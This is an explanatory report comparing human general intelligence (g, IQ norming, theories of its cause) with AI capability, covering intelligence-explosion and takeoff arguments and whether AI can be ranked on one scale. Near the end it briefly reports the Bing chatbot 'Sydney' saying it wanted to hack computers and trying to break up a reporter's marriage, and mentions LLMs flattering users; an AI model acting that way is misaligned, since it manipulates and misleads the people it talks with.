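# Human General Intelligence and AI Capability: What the Comparison Can Say About Superhuman Systems

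## What general intelligence and IQ scores measure in people

In psychology, general intelligence means whatever people's scores on many different mental tests have in common. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test will probably also do better than average at mental arithmetic, rotating shapes in the mind and repeating a string of digits backwards. Psychologists summarise this shared part of the scores in a single statistic called g. An IQ (intelligence quotient) score is roughly an estimate of how a person's g compares with other people's.

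Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers also use the term "general intelligence" for a goal, a machine that can handle the wide range of intellectual tasks that people can. They borrow human measures too, and speak of an AI system's IQ or of a future system being a certain number of standard deviations above humans (the standard deviation, or SD, is the usual measure of spread in a set of scores). Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, remarks that the AI debate about general intelligence has largely proceeded without reference to research on human testing, which already had a definition of the term.

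### Spearman's finding

The definition goes back to 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman set out in *General Intelligence* to measure how closely different abilities go together in schoolchildren. At one preparatory school he had the pupils' grades in four subjects, a ranking of their musical talent, and a test of how well each pupil could tell two nearly identical tones apart. For each pair of measures he computed a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means the two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means a pupil's standing on one doesn't help predict whether they stand high or low on the other.

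| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | | | | | |
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| *Loading, principal component* | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| *Loading, one-factor model* | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

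(The two bottom rows are a modern calculation on Spearman's correlations, explained below.)

All fifteen correlations are positive, though some are odd. For example, musical talent correlates more strongly with classics than with telling tones apart. Psychologists call this all-positive pattern the positive manifold. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, report that hundreds of studies have found it since, and think it may be the most replicated result in psychology.

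Measurement errors lower correlations, so Spearman devised a correction for them. In a village school, ratings of the children's intelligence correlated 0.38 on average with tests of their senses. The ratings correlated 0.55 with one another, and the sensory tests correlated 0.25 with one another. Dividing 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25) gives slightly more than 1. After averaging this with the result of another formula, Spearman concluded that the element common to the intelligence ratings was the same as the element common to the sensory tests. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the first result suggests that his conclusion depended heavily on the correction, which he applied to three weakly related sensory tests.

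Spearman was more careful about what the common element might be. He attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and left its nature for later. Most of the theoretical argument since then has been about whether it is one function or a group of them.

### How one factor comes out of many correlations

Principal component analysis is the simplest way to summarize such a table. It first rescales every measure to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation), so six measures have a total variance of 6. It then finds the weighted sum of the six scores that varies most across pupils, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table, λ₁. The share of variance it explains is λ₁ divided by the total variance.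 For Spearman's table, λ₁ is about 4.10, so the share is 4.10/6, or 68%.

A measure's loading is its correlation with that weighted sum. Classics has the highest loading, at 0.94, and music the lowest, at 0.72.

The share of variance is nearly the average correlation in another form. If K tests all correlate with one another at the same value r, the share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. The average correlation in Spearman's table is 0.61, and for six tests the formula gives 68% again.

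Factor analysis makes the stronger assumption that each score is a loading times one common factor, plus a remainder unique to that test. If this is right, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. For classics and music the product is 0.96 × 0.65 = 0.62, and the observed correlation is 0.63. The common factor's share of the variance is the average squared loading, about 63% for this table. This is lower than the principal component's 68% because a principal component also includes some of the variance unique to each test.

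The first principal component and a factor model can account for noticeably different shares of the variance in the same test scores. In a 2020 genetic study, de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues analysed seven short cognitive tests from the UK Biobank, a very large British health study. The average correlation between the tests was only 0.23. The first principal component accounted for 35.8% of the variance, while a factor model accounted for 26.5%.

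Krakauer says the first principal component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in human test batteries. Kovacs and Conway cite estimates of 40% and 50% for g. De la Fuente and colleagues give a lower range, about 25 to 50%, depending on who takes the tests and which tests they take. Spearman's 68% is high, probably because most of his measures were school subjects taught to the same pupils.

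If g has a share of 50%, half of the variation between people, summed over the whole battery, lies along one dimension. This doesn't mean that half of a person's thinking or half of their correct answers depend on g. The remaining variation comes from single tests, measurement error, and clusters of related tests. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation. To account for these clusters, modern models place broad abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, between the tests and g.

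Whenever every correlation in a table is positive, a general factor can be extracted on which every test loads positively. Kovacs and Conway treat this mathematical fact as an axiom. It means that finding a general factor adds nothing to the finding of a positive manifold. The factor's size, however, is an empirical matter. If ten tests all correlate at 0.05, their first component explains under 15% of the variance, which is too little to base a theory on. Human g explains much more, and it is stable. Krakauer cites work in which the g factors from independently built test batteries correlated above 0.95, and notes that g predicts school attainment, job performance and health.

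### How an IQ score is made

To set IQ scores, a test publisher first gives the battery to a norming sample, usually a few thousand people chosen to resemble the population in traits such as age, sex and schooling. Within each age group, the publisher ranks the raw scores and maps each rank to the matching point on a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15. Someone who outscores 84% of their age group is 1 SD above the mean and gets 115, and someone who outscores 97.7% gets 130. In practice, publishers apply the same principle to each subtest and again to the total.

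The rarity of a score then follows from the shape of the curve:

| SDs above the mean | IQ | People at or above |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 115 | about 1 in 6 |
| +2 | 130 | about 1 in 44 |
| +3.1 | 146–147 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| +4 | 160 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| +5 | 175 | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| +6.3 | 194–195 | about 1 in 7 billion |

With roughly 8 billion people alive, the most extreme person would be at about +6.3 SD, a figure calculated from the curve. A norming sample of 2,000 people should contain about two at or above +3.1 SD, so the lower rows of the table depend on the assumption that the bell shape holds far beyond anyone in the sample.

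A score made like this is norm-referenced, meaning it gives a person's rank in a reference population. The scale has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. The step from 100 to 115 also may not cover the same amount of ability as the step from 130 to 145. The publisher made the steps equal in SDs, which doesn't make them equal in problems solved or things understood.

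The reference population's performance also changes over time. Kovacs and Conway report gains as high as 15 IQ points per generation on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete abstract patterns, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic scores rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. After a 15-point gain, answers that earned 100 on the older Raven's norms would earn about 85 on the new ones.

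### Why the scores correlate

None of this explains why the correlations are positive. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two things called g. Psychometric g is the statistic that factor analysis extracts, and hardly anyone disputes it. Psychological g would be something in people that causes the correlations, and researchers disagree about it.

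The most direct explanation is that people differ in one underlying capacity that every test draws on. Spearman later called it mental energy. Other candidates include the speed of mental operations, the efficiency of nerve transmission, working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and brain size. Several of these correlate with test scores, but van der Maas and colleagues find that the field accepts none of them as the single cause. According to Kovacs and Conway, the integrity of the brain's white matter, one of the more promising candidates, explains about 10% of the variance in g.

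Critics of g also point out that damage to one part of the brain can ruin a patient's spatial ability and spare verbal ability, while damage elsewhere can do the reverse. This is hard to reconcile with a single ability underlying both. A defender of g can answer that the injuries affect narrower abilities lower in the hierarchy. Arthur Jensen, one of g's leading defenders, in any case saw it as a source of differences between people, visible only when one compares many of them, and denied that it was a mental process.

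Genetics has not settled the matter either. De la Fuente and colleagues found that a single genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variance in the seven Biobank tests, from 9% for reaction time to 95% for a test that requires planning and switching. Many of the same genes therefore affect performance across the tests. But we would expect this under nearly any theory in which the tests draw on shared parts, or in which the parts help each other grow.

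**Sampling.** In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without a general ability behind it. Suppose the mind contains a very large number of small, independent processes, and every test uses a random selection of them. Two tests will then correlate because they share some processes. If each test adds up the contributions of half of all the processes, any two tests will on average share half the processes they each use, and their correlation is 0.5.

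More generally, if one test uses a fraction p of the processes and another a fraction q, the expected correlation is √p × √q. This is a product of one number for each test, as in a one-factor model. A test's "loading" is then the square root of the fraction of processes it uses. This fits with later mathematical work, which Kovacs and Conway quote, that found no statistical way to tell the sampling model from a model with a causal g.

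The objections to sampling come from other evidence, and van der Maas and colleagues list them. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, though they ought to use few processes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, though they ought to overlap a great deal. And brain damage should impair nearly everything a little, when in fact it sometimes impairs one thing a lot. (So injuries make trouble for Thomson as well as for a single general ability.)

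**Mutualism.** Van der Maas and colleagues offer an explanation from ecology. In a group of small lakes, those with better water quality might also have more plant life and larger fish stocks. A biologist could explain this without a hidden "lake quality" substance, because the parts of an ecosystem support each other. The researchers suggest that mental processes also support each other as a child develops. For example, better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, and those strategies help the child use memory more effectively.

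In their model, each process xᵢ grows towards a limit Kᵢ, set by that person's biological resources for that process, and gets an additional push from every other process:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here aᵢ is the growth rate of process i, and Mᵢⱼ is how much process j helps process i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, that is, when each process has reached its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

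The simulation included 1,000 people with 16 processes each. Every person's limits were drawn independently, so a high limit on one process did not predict high limits on the others. When the processes did not help each other (all M at zero), the final abilities were uncorrelated. With every M set to just 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. A comparison version with correlated limits, which stand in for a causal g, produced practically the same results. Stronger help within clusters of processes than between them produced the familiar hierarchy, with broad abilities below a general factor.

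This shows that mutual help would be enough, but not that it actually happens. Theories of g explain little about childhood, whereas this model implies that very early scores should predict adult scores poorly, because the help has not yet had time to spread. A study that followed children from infancy found essentially no correlation between scores in the first three years and scores at 18.

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory keeps Thomson's idea that tests share processes, and adds that the ones they share most often are executive processes, which keep attention on a task, hold a goal in mind and shut out distraction. Kovacs and Conway (2019) describe these processes as a bottleneck, because a person who loses track of the task fails the item however good their vocabulary or spatial sense. In Thomson's model, by contrast, the processes add up, so a surplus of one can make up for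 a shortage of another.

The bottleneck accounts for some findings that a general ability alone does not obviously predict. A person's worst performances predict g better than their best ones. Backward digit span, which needs more control, loads more highly on g than forward span. Correlations between tests are weaker among people of high ability, whose scores are seldom limited by attention and depend more on specific talents. If this explanation is right, g describes the lower and middle parts of the human range better than the top.

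Kovacs and Conway concede that "executive processes" is still a rather global label. They report support for a new prediction, that the weakening at high ability is stronger in working memory than in simple short-term memory, though the support comes from their own study. They view g as an index, much like socioeconomic status, which summarizes a person's income and education but doesn't cause them.

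The single causal capacity currently looks like the weakest of these proposals, mainly because a century of searching has not found it. But for the alternatives, researchers have mostly shown only that they could produce the correlations. The case for g as a statistic is very strong whichever theory of its cause is true.

### Two senses of "general intelligence"

Everything above concerns differences between people. Kovacs and Conway give the example of the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have abilities and limitations but no g, because there would be nobody left to differ from. If everybody's raw score on every mental test doubled overnight, people would be far more capable, yet every correlation would stay the same, g would account for the same share of the variance, and the average IQ would again be 100 after the next norming.

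People who write about AI usually use "general intelligence" to mean the ability, shared by healthy humans, to learn a huge variety of tasks that nobody is born knowing how to do, such as sailing, welding and calculus. Chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours, learn far fewer. Factor analysis of human test scores cannot detect this ability, because everyone who took the tests has it.

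A strong general factor does not require any such ability either. If we timed fifty pocket calculators with different levels of battery charge at addition, multiplication and square roots, the ones with the freshest batteries would be fastest at all three. One factor would explain nearly all the variance in their times, even though none of the calculators can learn anything.

This report uses g only for humans. The same kind of statistic for any other population is called a general factor, and Krakauer has computed one for a set of AI models. A system's generality is the range of tasks it can do, and we can ask about it even if no other system of its kind exists. An IQ of 200 for a machine would rank it among people but would not show how many kinds of task it could learn.

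## The view that intelligence is one scale and humans occupy a short part of it

The people who have argued longest that machines could become superintelligent mostly start from the difference between humans and other animals, not from g. They ask how much further the same kind of difference could go.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided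 it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only one, the design of machines. An intelligence explosion follows only if the machines get better at design fast enough to keep up with the difficulty of each new improvement, though Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, supplied the picture that many people now associate with the view. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) he describes the scale of intelligence as it appears in everyday life, a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He calls this "a rather parochial view of intelligence", since other humans are the only minds we deal with socially. On his own line, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left end, and the line carries on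 to the right. (When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram, he thought Einstein should be way off to the right.)

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same picture in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared AI progress to a train that might not even slow down at "Humanville Station" and is "likely to swoosh right by."

### The steps of the argument

The first step in the argument is that human brains are nearly alike. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and both learned a language as small children without formal lessons. Whatever separates them must be a small adjustment to a shared design. This is true, but it doesn't show that their abilities are similar, because a mouse has the same three brain structures and is far less intelligent than either of them.

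On this view, small differences in brains can produce huge differences in achievement. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains, yet humans have been to the moon. Yudkowsky infers that better mental algorithms must have mattered as well as size, since evolution can enlarge a brain fairly quickly, and that steady gains in ability can't always have required exponentially more brain. He also thinks we exaggerate the gap between Einstein and everyone else. His *Einstein's Superpowers* criticizes the habit of treating Einstein and Newton as if they had something magical. He lost the habit himself after reading a history of the earlier physics that Einstein knew.

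The third step is that there is no reason to think the best human performance is a limit. Bostrom suggested that we are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilization, because we started one as soon as we were able to. He also pointed out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second.

Proponents conclude from these steps that an AI system might pass through the human range quickly. This is the weakest step in the argument. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* grants for the sake of argument that the human range is narrow, but objects that the argument from the picture "is silent with respect to likely development timespans", so nothing follows about how long AI development takes to cross that range.

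The objection is correct, and Bostrom's own model of the process helps to show why. He distinguished a slow takeoff, which takes decades or centuries to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, from a moderate one (months or years) and a fast one (minutes to days), as the online summary *Superintelligence 6* sets out. His equation for the speed is:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

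Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort applied to improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the AI does all of its own design work, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence I. Then dI/dt = cI/R, where c is a constant and R is the recalcitrance. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises in proportion to I, growth is linear, and if R rises faster than I, growth slows over time.

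If intelligence grows exponentially, the time needed to get from one level to another is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the ratio between the levels. Nobody has yet defined a unit for measuring that ratio, but if Einstein is twice as intelligent as the village idiot, an AI needs one doubling to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. If he is a hundred times as intelligent, it needs between six and seven. With a doubling time of one day, the AI passes Einstein within a week in either case. With a doubling time of two years, it takes two years in the first case and about thirteen in the second. The width of the human range makes some difference, but whether anyone would have time to react depends on the doubling time, which the picture of mouse, chimpanzee and Einstein doesn't show.

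### What the view does not claim

The main proponents of this picture don't treat the line as an IQ scale extended to the right. Bostrom asks us to imagine learning that some future AI has an IQ of 6,455, and says we would have no idea what it could do. IQ scores are informative about people because we know how they relate to school results and job performance, but we have no such data for the AI. We wouldn't even know whether it had as much general intelligence as an ordinary adult, because it might have only a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for solving IQ test questions.

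Yudkowsky separates the two senses of general intelligence with a comparison to flight. Someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay in the air at all. It wouldn't help much to measure a hundred pigeons, extract a common factor from their speeds and turning circles, and call it "Fly-Q". Fly-Q corresponds to g, and staying in the air corresponds to the human ability to learn. He counts the existence of g as only minor evidence for a general ability.

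So a finding that AI systems have no general factor would slightly weaken the support for this view, but would not refute it by itself. The view does depend on three other claims: very different minds are roughly comparable in overall ability, there is a lot of room above the best humans, and something causes fast progress through the human range. The second claim has the best evidence.

### Sotala's evidence from human experts

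In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala draws on research on human expertise to consider how far AI could surpass humans. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from small amounts of data, to predict which actions will best further one's goals. Experts make these predictions using mental representations, patterns built up from practice and feedback that let them see what matters in a situation. In unfamiliar situations, they also run mental simulations.

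The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations tend to involve about three causal factors and six steps, and suspected that working memory sets the limit. An AI system might simulate many more factors, and might investigate several parts of a question at once and combine the results. Sotala warns that this would take more than adding computer memory. People with better working memory may just be better at telling relevant from irrelevant information, and that could depend on how a brain is organized.

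Sotala then looks at how much difference a moderate improvement makes. In the Good Judgment Project, volunteers forecast political and economic events, and the organizers scored them on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.5. After the first year, the best forecasters scored 0.25, against 0.37 for the others. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Many of them spent only a few hours a day on forecasting, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. Sotala infers that prediction doesn't always require exponentially more thought for each extra step into the future.

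His other evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able people since the 1970s. It allows a comparison within the top 1% of ability:

| Group | Earned a doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Earned a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | about 1% | | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
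| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | | | 19% |

The benefits of higher ability don't level off anywhere in this table, though part of the difference may come from the better schools and universities that higher scores open up. The data necessarily stop at the best humans, but Sotala argues that it would be an odd coincidence if the benefits ran out at the same point. The size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs, the speed of nerve signals and the space taken up by wiring all seem to limit human intelligence, and none of these has anything to do with how useful more intelligence would be.

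I think this is the best argument that intelligence can exceed the human maximum, though it doesn't show by how much. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, since small measurement errors grow over time in systems such as the weather, and that no intelligence could plan for every contingency. He also grants that returns could have been diminishing all along.

He became more cautious about speed. The abstract of a pre-review version of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first written in 2016, says it remains plausible for AI systems to become dominant actors within days or weeks. The revised abstract omits this claim, and the revised text says only that we can't rule out significant real-world capabilities "in a relatively brief time".

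### Whether the human range is short

*The range of human intelligence*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, argues that the human range is large compared with the part of the scale below it. On almost any task, some people do no better than someone in a coma would, and others perform at every level between that and the world champion's. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. The best runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile, although their bodies have nearly the same design.

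Critics on the forums where Yudkowsky's picture circulates go further and say that in mathematics, programming, writing and most games, the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Putnam competition is designed to separate very strong students from one another, so a large spread of scores reflects the choice of questions. The human range would look tiny on questions that every adult can answer and no chimpanzee can. Practice also confounds the comparison. The median adult is terrible at chess mainly because they have hardly played, and a thousand years ago the median adult could not read. AI Impacts acknowledges that differences in learning, or in skills that aren't cognitive, might explain much of the spread.

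The choice of unit matters at least as much. Chess has an unusually good one, the Elo rating. If one player is rated D points above another, the expected ratio of their scores is 10^(D/400) to 1, so a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent. A program that moves at random would have a rating near 0, a typical club or online player about 1,000, and the world champion about 2,850.

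The gap from the typical player to the champion is 1,850 rating points, less than twice the gap from random play to the typical player. When the gaps are converted to odds, the lower one is about 300 to 1 and the upper one about 42,000 to 1, so the upper gap is more than a hundred times as large. People can therefore use the same ratings to argue that the human range is narrow or that it is wide.

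Points are better than odds for drawing a line because they add up. If Ana beats Ben at odds of 10 to 1 and Ben beats Carl at odds of 10 to 1, the model predicts that Ana will beat Carl at odds of 100 to 1, which corresponds to adding the two gaps in points (400 + 400 = 800). The strongest chess programs have ratings of roughly 3,600, though these come mostly from games against other programs. Humans therefore take up more than three quarters of the line from random play to the best existing play, so chess looks nothing like Yudkowsky's picture. But chess has a ceiling, since nobody can do better than perfect play, and scientific research may not have one nearby.

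Evidence on the other side comes from David Wechsler, who created the most widely used IQ tests. His book *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935) collected measurements of human abilities that have a true zero, such as running speed and memory span. After leaving out the most extreme people at each end, he found that the best were usually only two or three times as good as the worst.

Wechsler's figures can be reconciled with Shockley's. If the number of papers a person publishes depends on the product of four abilities, such as having ideas, working hard, writing clearly and knowing when to stop, and people differ by up to a factor of 2.5 in each, then the most productive person can publish about 39 times as much as the least productive (2.5⁴). A narrow range of basic capacities could therefore produce a wide range of achievements. The same arithmetic would apply to machines. A system only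 moderately better than people at every part of a job might produce far more than any person.

AI Impacts makes another point, which I think damages the original argument more than any measurement of the human range's width. Every generation introduces new harmful mutations, so we should expect people to differ in ability however hard it is to build or improve a brain. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better. The gap between the village idiot and Einstein may largely depend on how many parts are slightly broken. If so, we can infer little from the similarity of their brains about how much work engineers would need to get from one to the other, or from Einstein to something better.

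### How long AI has taken to cross it

A more direct approach is to look at tasks where AI started below most humans and ended above all of them, or nearly. AI Impacts collected these cases:

| Task | What AI progressed from and to | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo of about 1,300 to 2,800 | about 40 years |
| Go | most of the range from beginner to top professional | about 25 years |
| Checkers | a respectable amateur's challenger (1952) to a win over the second-highest-rated player ever (1994) | about 40 years |
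| *Jeopardy!* | the lower end of champion level to beating Ken Jennings (2011) | 2 or 3 years |

AI finished crossing the human range in chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go took longer than the table suggests, because the ratings behind the estimate stop in 2013, three years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The *Jeopardy!* figure covers only the top of the range, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range would have taken at least ten years. Robots were still at the slow, fumbling end of the range in general physical manipulation when AI Impacts wrote the page.

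On this record, crossing the human range takes decades, though AI Impacts notes that the best-documented cases are board games and that general intelligence may behave differently. The time also depends on whether we measure the field's progress or one system's training. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with only the rules of chess and, after about four hours of playing against itself, had crossed the entire human range and overtaken one of the strongest existing programs. It could do so only because researchers had spent decades learning how to build such systems, so a forecaster who wants to know how much warning people will get should count those decades too. The four hours would be the relevant figure only if a single training run could take a general system from harmless to dangerous, with no intermediate systems for anyone to notice first.

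More recent crossings have been much faster, even by the slower measure. In early 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed at about the level of the median entrant in programming contests on the website Codeforces. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a Codeforces rating of about 2,700 for its o3 model, announced in December 2024, which placed it ahead of 99.8% of competitors. AI systems had crossed most of the upper half of the human range in about three years. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. A year later, models from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35, enough for gold, although some of the teenage contestants scored higher.

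Someone who thinks the human range is short can point out that the time AI takes to cross it has fallen from decades to a few years, and that chess and Go programs kept improving after they passed the best humans. The recent systems were also mostly general language models with extra training, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess.

Someone who thinks the human range is wide can answer that three years is much longer than days or weeks, and that people could watch the systems pass through the intermediate levels. Programming contests and olympiads also give quick, clear feedback, and Sotala expects expertise to be easiest to acquire with such feedback. Managing a company or planning a research programme gives much less of it.

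AI may be crossing the human range faster because companies have greatly increased the computing power and the number of researchers they devote to it, so the falling times don't show that the range is narrow. I think the record supports the claim that AI need not stop or slow down at human level, but so far it doesn't support the claim that AI as a whole will cross the range in weeks. That would probably require AI systems to take over most of the work of improving AI, as Good imagined.

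Yudkowsky's line is hard to test on language models because it comes with no procedure for deciding where on it they belong. If GPT-2 (2019) counts as a chimpanzee and GPT-4 (2023) as slightly smarter than the village idiot, the line seems to predict an Einstein within about a year of GPT-4, which didn't happen. But that failure may only mean that it was wrong to count GPT-2 as a chimpanzee. GPT-2 could write grammatical English, which no chimpanzee can do, and it couldn't find food, climb a tree or recognize a rival.

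## The view that AI ability cannot be ranked on one scale

GPT-2 is hard to rank against a chimpanzee because each can do things the other can't, and some philosophers think better tests would not remove the difficulty. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against what they call the linear model, which assumes that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. In a short summary of the paper, they give the usual order for animals, from nematode worms at the bottom through frogs, cats and apes to humans. People who accept the model fit AI into the same order, with "narrow AI" such as a chess program below us, artificial general intelligence (AGI) about level with us, and superintelligence above us.

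"Linear" here refers to ranking intelligence on a single scale, not to how fast it grows. Predictions that intelligence will grow exponentially use the linear model because they too need such a scale. Bostrom's takeoff equation, for example, represents a system's intelligence as a single quantity.

### The arbitrary-weighting argument

Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that a system has more general intelligence the more kinds of goals it can use information to reach, and the more kinds of environments it can do this in. To measure this with a single number, we would have to list the kinds of tasks, decide how much each one matters, score a system on all of them and combine the scores. We might add a penalty so that a system can't make up for being very bad at something important by being very good at chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that for any such scoring model, there will always be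 another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

The simplest version of the calculation is a weighted sum, S = Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the system's performance on task i and wᵢ is that task's weight. The score also depends on how the list divides the tasks. If it splits language into twelve tasks and leaves vision as one, language counts twelve times as much as vision when all tasks have equal weight. The units matter too, because the same gap in performance can look small or enormous, as a gap in chess skill can depending on whether it is given in Elo points or odds.

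Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider it anthropocentric to compare abilities using the tasks that humans do and care about, although that is an obvious choice. People can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea. Calling a language model stupid because its computer was left in the desert with no power supply would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for being bad at echolocation. A comparison with humans also requires specifying which humans. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ so much in culture, education and access to tools that "human level" has no well-defined reference point.

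Many weightings are possible, but they may still agree on how two systems rank. Suppose system A does at least as well as system B on every task. Under any weighting that doesn't count success against a system, every term in the difference between their totals, Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), is zero or positive, so A's total is at least as high as B's. This holds in any units that give better performance a higher number. The order can reverse only if each system beats the other at something. If A loses at just a handful of tasks, Model Y can rank B higher only by giving those tasks a huge weight or using units that make A's losses look huge. It is then hard to call Model Y about as plausible as Model X.

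Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If nearly all plausible metrics can give the same ranking for a chess machine and a human, they can do so for other systems too. The argument against a single scale therefore shows that some pairs of systems have no definite order, and how many such pairs there are is an empirical question. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale, because it only requires a system to greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest.

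The purpose of a comparison can also settle much of how to weight different abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest, and most people who compare AI with humans have a particular interest. Someone worried about AI systems seizing control should give a lot of weight to hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and none to dodging softballs while hovering (another of the paper's examples of things humans can't do). People will argue about such weights, but they can give reasons for them. The resulting ranking would apply only to that purpose, so an employer choosing a system to keep the accounts might need a different one.

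### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". The more an intelligence resembles ours, the more familiar it is, so dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either. They distinguish outward familiarity, acting as we do on tasks that require intelligence, from inward familiarity, doing so by the same mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, tests only outward familiarity in the use of language.

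Image classifiers, programs that label the objects in pictures, are their main example of strangeness. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, and yet the program mislabels it. Some critics took this as proof that such programs have no grasp of what they are labelling. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images which people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. In their view, a program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, and the mistake alone doesn't tell us how capable it is otherwise. (A blind spot can still be a good reason to keep a program out of a job where someone might exploit it.)

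An AI system can be ranked against people even if its internal workings are very different from ours. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that the "alienness" of AI can refer to several different properties, and that a system could be radically non-human while we still compare it with people at reasoning, planning or learning. Chess programs, for example, search through millions of positions a second, which no human player does, and the Elo system still rates them. An objection to the linear model therefore has to rest on uneven performance, where a system is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

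In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) calls systems with that pattern savant systems. She includes today's large language models (LLMs, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from vast amounts of text). They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also invent facts, agree too readily with the people they talk to and sometimes behave erratically. In February 2023, a chatbot that Microsoft was testing for its Bing search engine adopted an alter ego named Sydney, told a reporter that it wanted to hack into computers and tried to break up his marriage. Schneider's examples mostly come from systems of 2023 and 2024, so they are better evidence for the category than for how any current model behaves.

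The term comes from savant syndrome, in which a person with a disability has one extraordinary skill, such as naming the day of the week for any date across centuries. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people find the concept deeply problematic because others have often used it to stereotype them. They also think people with savant syndrome are a human counterexample to the assumption that high ability in one area goes with high ability in others. But human g is a tendency across a population, so it can hold despite exceptions.

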